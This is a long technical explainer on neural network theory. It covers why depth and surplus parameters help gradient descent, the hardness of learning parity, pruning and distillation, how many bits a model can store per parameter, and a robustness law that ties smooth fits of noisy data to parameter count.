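These results are about specially constructed functions. Applying the tent sixty times gives a function that rises and falls 2^59 times between 0 and 1, which is unlike anything people measure. The theorem also doesn't show whether gradient descent would find the right parameters. Telgarsky left open the problem of describing all the functions that need depth.

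### What the compactness costs

A formula with few parameters cannot set a large number of coefficients independently. For one output of the wing, Chrysos and colleagues' survey suggests a cubic formula of the form

c + (a·x) + (b·x)(d·x) + (e·x)(f·x)(g·x)

where x is the list of inputs and each bracket is a weighted sum of all 203 of them. Multiplied out, it contains every monomial of degree 3 or less, but it has only 1,219 parameters. Changing one weight in the last product changes the coefficients of 20,706 monomials at once. In return, there are far fewer numbers to determine. The wing's 400,000 examples, too few for a full cubic, are plenty for 1,219 parameters, provided that some formula of this shape fits.

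The ties between coefficients can be exact equations. If one quadratic takes the output of another as its input, the result has degree 4, and its coefficients always satisfy

c3³ − 4·c4·c3·c2 + 8·c4²·c1 = 0

where c1 is the coefficient of x, c2 that of x², and so on. For two rounds of 4x(1 − x), this is 2,097,152 − 2,621,440 + 524,288 = 0. Most polynomials of degree 4 break this equation, so no pair of quadratics can produce them. *PDE constraints on smooth hierarchical functions computed by neural networks* (2020) derives equations of this kind for larger networks.

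Counting the independent directions in which a network's polynomial can vary shows how small a part of the space of polynomials the network can reach. Suppose a network has ten inputs, two layers of ten units that each cube a weighted sum, and one output, for a total of 210 parameters. Doubling the weights going into a unit has no effect if the weights coming out shrink to compensate, which removes one degree of freedom for each of the 20 units. The polynomial can therefore vary in at most 190 independent directions, by the general bound in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (2025). Every term has degree 9, and ten inputs have 48,620 monomials of that degree. A network reaches the bound if its units raise their sums to a high enough power, according to a formula in *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks* (Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026).

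Even a network with more parameters than coefficients can miss some polynomials. With two inputs and two cubing units, the output is p·u³ + q·v³, where u and v are weighted sums of x1 and x2. This network has six parameters for the coefficients of four possible monomials, but it cannot produce x1·x2·(x1 + x2). That polynomial is zero along three lines (x1 = 0, x2 = 0 and x1 = −x2), while a sum of two cubes is zero along only one line, unless it is zero everywhere, because u³ is a fixed multiple of v³ only when u is a fixed multiple of v. Adding a third unit lets the network produce the polynomial, as ((x1 + x2)³ − x1³ − x2³)/3. *Minimal Filling Architectures for Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026), which studies how wide the layers must be to reach every polynomial, also gives the two-unit network as an example that cannot reach them all.

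ReLU networks have a similar limit. Telgarsky studied how well a network of fixed shape can fit points randomly labeled 0 or 1. Once the number of points is well above the number of parameters times the square of the number of layers, it is almost certain that every setting of the parameters gets at least a quarter of the labels wrong.

### Fixed features and learned features

A feature is a function of the inputs, such as a monomial or the output of a unit, that a model uses to compute its output. Some methods fix their features in advance, using a list of monomials or units with random weights, and fit only the coefficients. Fitting the coefficients is then a convex problem, but it can require an enormous amount of data. The number of monomials of degree k in d inputs grows as d^k, and so does the number of examples needed to learn them all. For cubic terms in 1,000 inputs, d^k is a billion.

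A network can need far fewer examples if the output depends on only a few combinations of the inputs. Suppose the output is a cubic polynomial in u, a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs. A general cubic in 1,000 inputs has 167,668,501 coefficients, but this one is determined by the 1,000 weights in u and the four coefficients of the cubic in u.

Gradient descent can find such a combination without trying the alternatives. Consider a unit v·s(w·x) at the start of training, where the weights w are tiny and s(z) is close to ½z² near zero. The network's output is nearly 0, so its error is about −y, where y is the target. By the chain rule, a step of gradient descent changes w by about

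η·v·Cw

where η is the step size and C is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the average of y·xi·xj over the examples.

Suppose the inputs are independent draws from the standard bell curve and y = x1² − 1. The entry of C that averages y·x1² is 2, and every other entry is zero. Cw is therefore (2·w1, 0, 0, …), so the step changes only the weight on x1, the only input y depends on. If y depended on a weighted sum of the inputs instead, the step would change each input's weight in proportion to its weight in that sum.

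With a limited number of examples, the entries that should be zero are small random numbers, which add noise to the step. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, show that repeated steps remove this noise, because each step multiplies the useful directions by more than the noisy ones. Too many steps would turn every unit towards the strongest direction and lose the others, so their method stops training the first layer after roughly √(log d) steps and then trains the outer weights. For a polynomial of fixed degree in a fixed number of combinations, the number of examples needed grows only slightly faster than d. With a single step it grows as d², which matches an earlier result.

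The theorem requires bell-curve inputs, outputs without noise, very small starting weights and separate data for the two layers. It also requires every useful direction to show up in a table like C, although changing the loss function can sometimes reveal directions that squared error misses. Zhang and colleagues ran a small test under more ordinary conditions, training both layers of a four-unit network with Adam on a multiple of x1² + ½x2². The number of examples needed was d^α, with α falling towards 1 as d increased.

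### What a third layer adds

When the useful combinations are nonlinear, another layer can help. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (Dandi, Pesce and colleagues, 2025) studies a three-stage function. It takes √d weighted sums of the d inputs, applies the same cubic polynomial to each, and adds the results with random weights to get a single number h. The output is tanh(h), where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1.

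The table gives the approximate number of examples each method needs, leaving out constant factors, with figures for d = 10,000. The layer counts include the output layer.

| Method | First success | Next improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed features | d² (100 million): quadratic part | d³ (1 trillion): cubic part |
| Two-layer network | d^1.5 (1 million): cubic approximation in the weighted sums | d³ (1 trillion): next part of the function |
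| Three-layer network | d^1.5 (1 million): whole function | None needed |

Finding √d weighted sums of d inputs means finding d·√d = d^1.5 weights. After that, only the √d sums matter, and a cubic in them has on the order of (√d)³ = d^1.5 coefficients. The two-layer network then has to fit tanh(h) with fixed features of those sums. The next part of the function has degree 6 in them, so fitting it takes (√d)⁶ = d³ examples. A three-layer network can learn h in its second layer, and then it only has to fit a curve in one variable.

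The argument for this example is heuristic, but Dandi and colleagues prove a theorem about a related class of functions. If there are d^ε weighted sums, with ε between 0 and 1, and the polynomial has degree k, a three-layer network needs about d^(1+ε) examples for its first layer, about d^(kε) for its second, and very few for its last.

Training in the theorem differs from normal practice. The inputs come from the bell curve, each layer trains separately, and every step uses new data. The second layer takes one large step, rescaled to account for correlations between the first layer's outputs. Without the rescaling, the second layer would need about d^(2kε) examples, which is d³ for the tanh example. The theorem also assumes the polynomials have equal weights and excludes final functions with a cubic part, such as tanh. Another condition rules out the sign of a product of three hidden numbers,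 which is related to the parity functions that are hard for gradient descent to learn.

Simulations suggest that some of these conditions matter less in practice. When Dandi and colleagues trained all three layers together with ordinary backpropagation, the network began to learn at around d^1.5 examples. It did better than a two-layer network and about as well as a network trained one layer at a time. These tests still used bell-curve inputs and a target built to have three stages.

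### Deep learning as repeated filtering

*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to deeper networks and applies it to photographs. The weights in these networks start close to zero, and those in later layers start much smaller than those in earlier ones. As a result, at the start of training each layer responds mainly to simple averages like those in C, with the outputs of the layer below in place of the inputs.

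This leads to a procedure that needs no backpropagation. For each layer, the procedure calculates C, keeps the directions that C stretches most, and feeds them through units with random weights to produce new features. It also keeps the direction with the strongest linear correlation with the target. After the last layer, it fits the output weights. A direction becomes learnable once its correlation with the target exceeds the noise from the limited number of examples.

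On this account, depth helps when each stage of the target shows up as a simple correlation in the features from the stage before. One test function of d inputs first computes √d hidden numbers that are quadratic in the inputs, then a quadratic function of those numbers, and finally a tanh. The second stage has degree 4 in the original inputs, so a method with fixed features needs about d⁴ examples to do better than guessing. The filtering procedure needs about d^2.5, because it can learn the two quadratic stages one after the other. For 100 inputs, that means 100,000 examples instead of 100 million, again ignoring constant factors. In simulations with 80 to 140 inputs, the error fell at about the predicted number of examples.

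Dandi and colleagues also tried the procedure on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, using it to tell animals from vehicles. It made fewer errors than random fixed features. The first filters it found in the pixels responded to colour and edges, much like the early filters in networks trained by gradient descent. Individual directions became stable at close to the predicted numbers of examples. These results are better evidence about real networks than the results on artificial functions, because nobody built the stages into the photographs.

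With few examples, or early in training, the procedure matched or outperformed gradient descent, but gradient descent overtook it with more data and more steps. When gradient descent trained the layers one at a time, each in turn moved towards the features the procedure had found. This pattern disappeared when all the layers trained together. Dandi and colleagues present the procedure as a model of early feature learning, not as a competitive training method.

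This account leaves out much of what happens when a large language model is trained. All the layers change together over many thousands of steps, so later layers can alter what earlier ones learn. Features may also depend on correlations among three or more quantities, which C does not record. The theory does not yet cover attention between tokens. We also don't know whether predicting the next token breaks down into stages that simple correlations could reveal one at a time.

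## Why descent works better with surplus parameters

A neural network needs far fewer parameters than a list of all the monomials it covers, but it usually has many more than its task requires. The usual loss does not penalize these surplus parameters, and they often make it easier to find good parameter values.

### No reward for a short formula

Adding 5·relu(x1) − 5·relu(x1) to the small network relu(x1 + x2) − 2·relu(x1 + x2 − 1) makes the formula longer but leaves every output unchanged, so the loss stays the same. Symbolic regression often penalizes extra terms, but the usual training of a large network does not.

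Most large networks do train with weight decay, the slight pull towards zero that AdamW applies to every parameter. In plain gradient descent, this amounts to a penalty on the sum of the squared parameters. It would gradually shrink the useless pair of relus above, but it doesn't always favour formulas with fewer terms. Suppose w1·x + w2·x has to equal x. With w1 = 1 and w2 = 0, only one term is needed, and the squares add up to 1. With both coefficients at ½, the squares add up to only ½, so weight decay favours the longer formula.

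With relus, weight decay can penalize one unit and two units equally when they compute the same function. A single unit v·relu(w·x) with v = w = 1 has squared weights that add up to 2. Two units with all four weights at 1/√2 (about 0.71) compute the same function, and their squared weights also add up to 2. So although weight decay can shrink away a unit that does nothing, it does not merge two units that do the same work.

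### Students the same size as their teachers

Nobody knows the smallest network that could match a large language model, so researchers study surplus parameters in problems where they already know a network size that is sufficient. In these problems, a student network starts from random parameters and learns to copy the outputs of a teacher network, whose parameters are fixed.

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, used teachers equivalent to relu(x1) + relu(x2) + … + relu(xk). The student was a sum of relus, each applied to an adjustable weighted sum of the inputs. The inputs followed the bell curve, which gives the average loss an exact formula, so there was no noise from limited data. They ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each combination of teacher and student sizes up to 20 units. When a run stopped at a loss well above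 zero, they used exact arithmetic to check that it was next to a bad local minimum, a setting that is not the best but that no small change can improve.

The table gives the share of runs that ended at a confirmed bad minimum.

| Teacher units | Student the same size | One extra unit | Two extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | 0% |
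| 18 | 90.0% | 36.9% | 0% |

The smallest failure, with six units in each network, shows how a student gets stuck. Five of its units nearly matched relu(x2) to relu(x6), but the sixth pointed the wrong way, with a weight of −0.60 on x1 where the teacher has 1. Any relu is the sum of two parts:

relu(z) = |z|/2 + z/2

Reversing a unit's direction changes the sign of its straight-line part, z/2, but doesn't change |z|/2. The other five units had each learned a weight of about 0.31 on x1, so the student's straight-line part in x1 had a slope of (5·0.308 − 0.60)/2 = 0.47, close to the teacher's 0.5. Because the other units compensate for the reversal, turning the sixth unit slightly towards the correct direction increases the loss.

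*Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) sorts such minima by the number of reversed units. With a 17-unit teacher and 10,000 random starts, a 17-unit student reached the perfect solution 13 per cent of the time, an 18-unit student 59 per cent and a 19-unit student 99.6 per cent. One extra unit eliminated every failure with a single reversed unit, but about a fifth of the runs still ended with three or four reversed units. The gain from the second extra unit is less certain, because a separate comparison in the same paper reports only 77.5 per cent success with 19 units, or 99.5 per cent when training also adjusts the multipliers outside the student's relus.

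### How an extra unit opens a way down

One explanation starts by splitting a unit of a stuck student into two halves, since relu(z) = relu(z/2) + relu(z/2). The output and the loss stay the same, but the halves can now turn in opposite directions. Suppose the original unit is relu(x1) and the halves become

relu(x1/2 + x2/10) + relu(x1/2 − x2/10)

At x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, the two halves give 0.6 and 0.4, which still add up to 1. At x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, they give 0.1 and 0, whereas the original unit gave 0. Turning the halves apart therefore raises the output near x1 = 0 and leaves it unchanged further away. If the student's output near x1 = 0 was too low on balance, this reduces the loss, and the stopping place has become a saddle point, where the slopes are zero but the loss curves downwards in some direction.

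Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, proved that any bad minimum has a suitable unit to split if the student is no larger than the teacher and the lengths of the student's weight lists add up to no more than the number of teacher units. They could not prove that every bad minimum meets the length condition, but all the minima they found in 500 runs for each size from 6 to 100 units did.

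Larger students can also have bad minima that don't come from splitting a smaller student's units, and the theorem does not cover those. Arjevani and Field proved in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) that adding units turns symmetric bad minima into saddles, and that less symmetric minima require more added units.

Surplus units also increase the number of perfect settings. A student the same size as the teacher has only isolated perfect settings, in which its units match the teacher's in some order. With one extra unit, two student units can split the output of one teacher unit between them in any proportion, so the perfect settings form continuous lines.

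A wide network is also more likely to start with a unit near a useful direction. If each random unit has a 1 per cent chance of starting close enough, ten units have about a 10 per cent chance of including one that does, and 500 units have a 99 per cent chance. Kohler (2025) proves a related result in *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network*, for networks made of many small networks side by side. If the target function is smooth, a good setting of the parameters probably lies close to the random start, and gradient descent can reach nearly the best possible accuracy for the amount of data. Descent can reach the same accuracy by adjusting only the output weights, so in this theorem the surplus parameters mostly provide many random features to choose from.

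More width does not always remove bad minima. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) constructs a teacher with two inputs and three units for which students of every width from three up have bad minima. Adding an adjustable straight-line term to the output removes them, because a reversed unit gets only the straight-line part wrong and the new term can correct that. The proof, which the researchers checked by computer, requires positive multipliers outside the relus and a teacher whose weight lists all lie in one plane.

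How easily a student can copy a teacher also depends on the teacher's parameters. In *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) found that teachers are usually harder to copy when their units point in similar directions than when they point in very different ones. They cite earlier work in which students twice as wide as the teacher still rarely matched certain teachers. In their own experiments, success rates rose when they used larger steps for the multipliers outside the relus or smaller steps for the constants inside.

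### A short formula that descent cannot find

Parity is a much harder case. Someone chooses a hidden subset of d bits, and the output depends on whether the number of 1s in that subset is odd or even. If we write each 1 as −1 and each 0 as 1, the output is the product of the hidden bits, such as x2·x5·x9, which is −1 when an odd number of them are −1.

A relu network with about 3d/2 units can represent the parity of any subset of d input bits. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks with 10d units on parities of random subsets. Learning became harder as d grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

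The reason lies in the formula for the slopes. Let p be the network's output, y the correct parity, and g the slope of p with respect to one parameter. The slope of half the squared error is the average of (p − y)·g over all inputs, which equals

(average of p·g) − (average of y·g)

Only the average of y·g depends on the hidden subset.

Any two different parities are uncorrelated. For example, the product of x1·x2 and x2·x3 is x1·x3, because x2² is always 1, and x1·x3 is equally often 1 and −1. There are 2^d parities, one for each subset. Uncorrelated functions behave like perpendicular axes, so a version of Pythagoras's theorem applies to them. If we square the average of y·g for each parity y and add up the squares, the total cannot exceed the average of g². For a randomly chosen parity, the expected square is therefore at most the average of g² divided by 2^d.

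With 30 bits, the part of the slope that depends on the subset, the signal, is typically no more than about 1/32,768 of the size of g. The random error from a batch of B examples is roughly 1/√B of the size of g, so it is larger than the signal unless the batch has around a billion examples, as many as there are possible inputs. With 100 bits, the signal is at most about 10^−15 of the size of g, well below the rounding error of the arithmetic normally used to train networks. This argument applies to any network with any parameter values, so adding units alone does not solve the problem.

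Yet the hidden subset is easy to find by other means. Go back to writing the bits as 0 and 1, and let c1 be 1 if the first bit is in the subset and 0 if not, and so on. Each example then gives an equation in which only odd and even matter. With three bits, suppose the inputs 110 and 011 both have odd parity and 111 has even parity:

- c1 + c2 is odd
- c2 + c3 is odd
- c1 + c2 + c3 is even

Comparing the first and last lines shows that c3 = 1. The middle line then gives c2 = 0, and the first gives c1 = 1, so the subset is the first and third bits. For 30 bits, a few more than 30 random examples are usually enough, and a computer can do the elimination in a fraction of a second. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, explains that averages can miss constraints that individual examples contain.

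Gradients from very small batches preserve more of that detail. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that stochastic gradient descent with small enough batches can learn parities quickly if the network begins with carefully constructed parameters, which can be chosen without knowing the subset. Ordinary random starting parameters lack this structure.

Elimination also depends on clean data, because a few wrong outputs make the equations contradict one another. With noisy outputs, even a subset of k bits out of n is hard to find. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) notes that every known algorithm needs a running time of roughly n raised to a multiple of k.

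### Parities of a few bits

Gradient descent can learn a parity when the hidden subset is small. Thirty bits have only 27,405 subsets of size four, out of about a billion subsets in all. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on parities of two to four bits out of 10, 20 or 30. With a suitable step size, every kind learned the parity within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of trials. The error usually stayed near 50 per cent for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

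Barak and colleagues showed that the network makes steady progress before the error changes, rather than finding the answer by luck in a long random search. For example, suppose there are five bits, the target y is x1·x2, and one unit starts as relu(x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5) with a small positive multiplier outside. The network's output is still close to zero, so a step of descent changes the weight on each bit in proportion to the average of y times that bit, with inputs that leave the relu inactive counted as zero. This average is 3/16 for x1 and x2, and −1/16 for each of the others. The weights on x1 and x2 therefore rise while the other three fall, long before the network's predictions improve.

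The difference shrinks as the number of bits grows. For k hidden bits out of n, the useful slopes are proportional to 1/n^((k−1)/2), so detecting them takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples. Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* that sign descent can succeed with about this many examples. The number of units it needs depends on k but not on n.

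Extra width can replace some of those examples, as *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) proved. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, derive a simple rule for the exchange in an idealised model of training:

(number of examples) × (effective width) ≈ n^(k−1)

Effective width is the number of substantially different features that the units compute at the start, so identical copies don't count. For three hidden bits out of 100, the product of the number of examples and the effective width is 10,000, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. A network could therefore combine 1,000 examples with 10 different features, or 100 examples with 100 features. Once the subset is known, about k units are enough to compute the parity, however large n is. So a network may need to be much wider to learn the parity than to compute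 it.

Partial answers also make the search easier. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) points out that revealing one bit of a three-bit parity leaves a two-bit parity, which takes far fewer examples to learn.

### Cutting a trained network down

If surplus units are there to help the search, it should be possible to remove them afterwards, and in the teacher-and-student experiments it is. Safran and colleagues proved that every active unit in a perfect student is a scaled-down copy of a teacher unit, and that the copies of each teacher unit add up to the original. Merging the copies leaves a student of the teacher's size with exactly the same outputs. A 17-unit student can therefore match the teacher exactly, although descent found such a student in only 13 per cent of Huang and colleagues' 17-unit runs.

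Units can sometimes be merged in other networks too. One squaring unit can replace two, because v1·z² + v2·(2z)² equals (v1 + 4·v2)·z². Kohn and colleagues studied deep networks whose units raise sums to a high power. They proved that the settings with removable units are exactly those where small parameter changes can alter the function in fewer independent ways than usual. They suggest that training may favour these settings, but their theorem does not cover training.

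Large trained networks rarely contain exact copies, so cutting them down usually changes their outputs a little. The simplest method, called pruning, sets the smallest weights to zero and trains the remaining ones further. In 2019 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin pruned trained image classifiers, reset the surviving weights to their original random values, and trained these smaller networks from there. Networks with less than 10 to 20 per cent of the original weights could match the full network's accuracy. With new random values, the same small networks learned more slowly and were less accurate. Frankle and Carbin compared the successful ones to winning lottery tickets, because a large network contains many possible small ones and is therefore more likely to include a good combination of connections and starting values. They had to train the large network first to find the winner, and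 for bigger networks later researchers had to reset the weights to their values from early in training instead of from the start.

Distillation trains a separate small network to imitate a large one. The probabilities the large network gives each possible answer are more informative than the correct answer alone. They might show that a handwritten 7 looks a little like a 1. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean tested this in 2015 on 10,000 images of digits. Their large network made 67 errors, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74.

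DeepSeek reported a similar result for language models in 2025. It trained a 32-billion-parameter model by rewarding correct answers, and the model solved 47 per cent of the problems in a mathematics competition. A model of the same size that learned from worked answers by DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, solved 72.6 per cent. So 32 billion parameters were enough for the higher score, but training by reward had not found values for them that achieved it. A better search might have found such values without the larger model's help.

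Pruning experiments give a rough idea of how many parameters trained language models can lose. In 2023 Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh set 50 to 60 per cent of the weights in a 175-billion-parameter model to zero, with little drop in accuracy and no retraining. Smaller models tolerate less pruning. When Mingjie Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA that year, its loss per token rose from 1.74 to about 1.98.

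Removing whole parts of a model saves memory more easily than setting scattered entries in its tables to zero. Andrey Gromov and colleagues reported at a 2025 conference that, with a little retraining, some open models could lose up to half their layers before their scores on question-answering tests fell sharply. The same year, Mike Lasby and colleagues removed half the experts from Kimi K2 and found almost no loss on coding and on using software tools. An expert that contributes little to those tasks may still matter for others.

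Some of a large network's parameters therefore help the search but are not needed once it has finished. But even with half its experts removed, K2 still has more than 500 billion parameters. Some of those may also be surplus that current pruning methods cannot identify, while others may store the many facts that a language model has to memorise.

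## How much size the data itself demands

Pruning can only shrink a network that gradient descent has already found. A perfect search would compare every possible formula and return the shortest one that fits the data, but for some data even that formula would be very long.

### Phone numbers and planets

The description length of a data set is the number of bits (0s and 1s) in the shortest recipe that reproduces it. Suppose a directory gives 1,000 people random seven-digit phone numbers. Each number is one of 10 million possibilities, so it takes log2(10,000,000), or about 23.25, bits to specify, and a list of all the numbers takes about 23,250 bits.

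No formula for a typical directory can be much shorter than the full list. There are fewer than 2^k formulas shorter than k bits, and each produces only one directory, so formulas more than 10 bits shorter than the full list can produce fewer than one in 1,000 of the possible directories. A neural network with 16-bit parameters would need about 1,450 of them to reproduce a typical directory, however good the search.

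A short formula gives the length of each planet's year. If a planet's average distance from the Sun is *a* times the Earth's, its year lasts *a*^1.5 Earth years. Mars, at 1.524 times the Earth's distance, takes 1.88 years to orbit the Sun, and Neptune, at 30.07 times, takes about 165. Listing the eight periods to three digits takes about 80 bits, and writing down the formula may take nearly as many. But the same formula works for asteroids, so adding 1,000 of them to the table would lengthen the list of periods by about 10,000 bits without lengthening the formula.

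Text contains both general patterns, such as grammar, and particular facts, and the loss measures them together. If a model gives probability p to the next token, a standard compression method can encode that token in about −log2 p bits, so a model with a lower loss gives a shorter encoding of the text. Some of the saving comes from the patterns and some from facts stored in the parameters.

### Storage per parameter

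No program can calculate the shortest description of every data set, but a model's probabilities give an estimate. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used such estimates to measure how much models store from data with no patterns to learn. Each training string had 64 tokens drawn at random from 2,048, which makes 11 bits per token and 704 per string. If a trained model's probabilities allow a string to be encoded in 100 bits, the model must have stored the other 604. Morris and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on larger and larger sets of strings until the total stored stopped rising.

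A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at 25.1 million bits, enough for about 36,000 strings, or 3.65 bits per parameter. Across 16 combinations of width and depth, the average was 3.51 bits with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 with 32-bit ones, so doubling the precision added very little. Morris and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds, because gradient descent may miss settings that store more. But a 16-bit parameter cannot hold more than 16 bits, so even a perfect search could shrink a 16-bit model full of random strings by a factor of only about four and a half.

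With real text, it is hard to separate memorising from generalising. A model that correctly completes a sum may have seen that sum in training, or it may be able to add. Morris and colleagues therefore compared each model with a larger reference model trained on much more text. If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a passage and the smaller model needs 170, the smaller model has memorised 30 bits about that passage. If the smaller model needs 200 or more, its measured memorisation is zero.

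The models memorised small collections of text almost entirely. As the text outgrew a model's capacity, the model memorised less of each passage and began to predict new text better. Morris and colleagues suggest that a full model has to share information between passages, which favours general patterns. With the largest collections, the models completed training passages word for word no more often than passages they had never seen.

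*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar method to another family of transformers, using random labels, and found about 0.8 bits per parameter rather than 3.6. Storage still grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, had earlier found that models store about 2 bits of facts per parameter. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each one a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and put these details into short biographies. Each person's details take about 48 bits, plus a few more for the name. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters can store the facts about nearly four million people.

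The two estimates measure different things. Morris and colleagues count every bit that shortens the encoding of the exact training strings, even if the model cannot complete any of them correctly. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the information in the facts, not anything the model stores about the wording. Their models could also use the facts to answer questions, which takes more than repeating a biography.

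The models stored 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when each fact appeared 100 times. When useless text made up seven-eighths of the training tokens, storage of facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Adding a marker at the start of each useful passage reduced that drop to a factor of 2.

As a rough estimate, Kimi K2's 1.04 trillion parameters could store about 3.7 trillion bits at 3.6 bits per parameter, or a quarter of a bit for each of its 15.5 trillion training tokens. Encoding a token of ordinary text takes roughly 2 bits even with a good predictor, so K2 could have memorised only a small part of its training data.

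It is much less clear how many parameters the world's facts require. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit in 7 billion parameters, a four-hundredth of K3's total. But *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database, would take about a trillion parameters with 100 passes through the data. The number of passes explains only a small part of the gap, and the rest depends mainly on which facts are counted.

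### Why rare cases need memory

Memorising random phone numbers is useful only if someone will ask for them again. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that memorising can also reduce the error on new examples, because many kinds of case appear only once or twice in real data.

Suppose a collection of n bird photographs includes one picture of an unusual species seen from below. If about one in n of all bird photographs is like this, another will probably turn up among the next n, and remembering the species will help. If such photographs are a thousand times rarer, remembering it will hardly ever matter. It is impossible to tell from a single example which is true, so the best policy is to remember all the single examples, including many that will never be useful.

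Feldman defines memorising by what happens when an example is missing from the training data. If a learner gives the right label 95 per cent of the time when it trains with the example and 20 per cent of the time without it, the memorisation score is 0.75. His theorem puts a price on failing to fit the single examples:

error ≥ lowest possible error + τ·(average number of single examples the learner gets wrong)

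Here τ is the average frequency, in the whole population, of a kind of case that has appeared exactly once in the training data.

Feldman considers 50,000 kinds of case and 50,000 examples, with the second most common kind half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17 per cent of the examples are then the only one of their kind, and τ is about 0.47/50,000. With ten equally common labels, a learner that guesses on these cases gets nine-tenths of them wrong. Its error is then about 0.17·0.47·0.9, or 7 percentage points, above the lowest possible error of about 15 per cent.

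The argument holds only if the learner does not know in advance which cases are common and cannot work out the rare labels from the other examples. If a pattern predicts those labels, the learner does not need to memorise them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, calls it unclear how far such results extend to typical data sets.

Privacy research provides some indirect evidence. Some training methods limit how much any one example can affect the result, which prevents a model from memorising individual labels. Feldman cites an experiment in which such a method lowered accuracy from 99.2 to 98 per cent on handwritten digits and from 92.8 to 82.7 per cent on photographs of house numbers. These methods also add noise during training, so errors on rare cases may explain only part of the drop.

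Feldman's theorem does not give the number of parameters a model needs. The 8,500 or so single labels in his illustration would take only about 28,000 bits to store, but a model also needs some way to recognise each kind of case. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can also combine rare features it has memorised to handle new examples.

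### Fitting noisy data smoothly

A formula with n parameters can usually pass through n points, as the three-parameter plant curve did, but it may swing steeply between them. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved that a formula needs many more parameters to avoid steep swings when each example has many inputs.

They measure steepness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in the output per unit of distance between two inputs. Suppose there are n examples with d inputs each, and the formula has p parameters. If the formula fits the training data more closely than the noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant is at least about

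(ε/σ)·√(n·d/p)

leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the outputs, and ε is the amount by which the mean squared training error falls below σ². With p = n, the square root is √d, which is 28 for images of 784 pixels. Keeping the constant at a fixed size as n and d grow takes about n·d parameters.

The theorem has these conditions:

- The examples are independent, with outputs between −1 and 1.
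- The outputs contain noise. Without it, a small formula might happen to fit everything smoothly.
- A small change in the parameters has a limited effect on the output, and no parameter is enormous.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of sources that do. This means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs.
- The number of inputs is large enough for the chosen ε, σ and Lipschitz constant. A slightly weaker version of the theorem does without this condition.

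Isoperimetry holds for bell curves and spheres in many dimensions. If a function has 784 suitably scaled inputs and a Lipschitz constant of 1, the chance that its value on a random input differs from its average by 0.5 or more is less than 10^−42.

The proof bounds the chance that a fixed formula fits purely random outputs of 1 and −1. To fit, the formula must be near 1 on about half the examples and near −1 on the rest, so it must be far from its average on many of them. If its Lipschitz constant is L, this happens with probability at most about e^(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly e^p noticeably different formulas, again leaving out a logarithmic factor. For there to be a reasonable chance that one of them fits, p must be at least about nd/L².

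This argument covers every setting of the parameters at once, so it holds even for a perfect search. Distillation does not help much either, because the bound still applies to the smaller network. Bubeck and Sellke also show that n(d + 1) numbers are enough when the inputs are spread well apart. Their formula is a lookup table that stores every example and uses each one to set the output for nearby inputs. It is about as small as a smooth fit to noisy data can be.

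Bubeck and Sellke compare the theorem with experiments in which other researchers trained networks on 60,000 handwritten digits to withstand small changes to the images. Accuracy under such changes jumped from about 10 to 90 per cent at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95 per cent at around 3 million. The images have 784 pixels but vary in far fewer independent ways. If d, the number of those ways, is between 15 and 150, n·d is roughly 1 to 10 million. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative, and the wide range for d makes a rough match easy to get.

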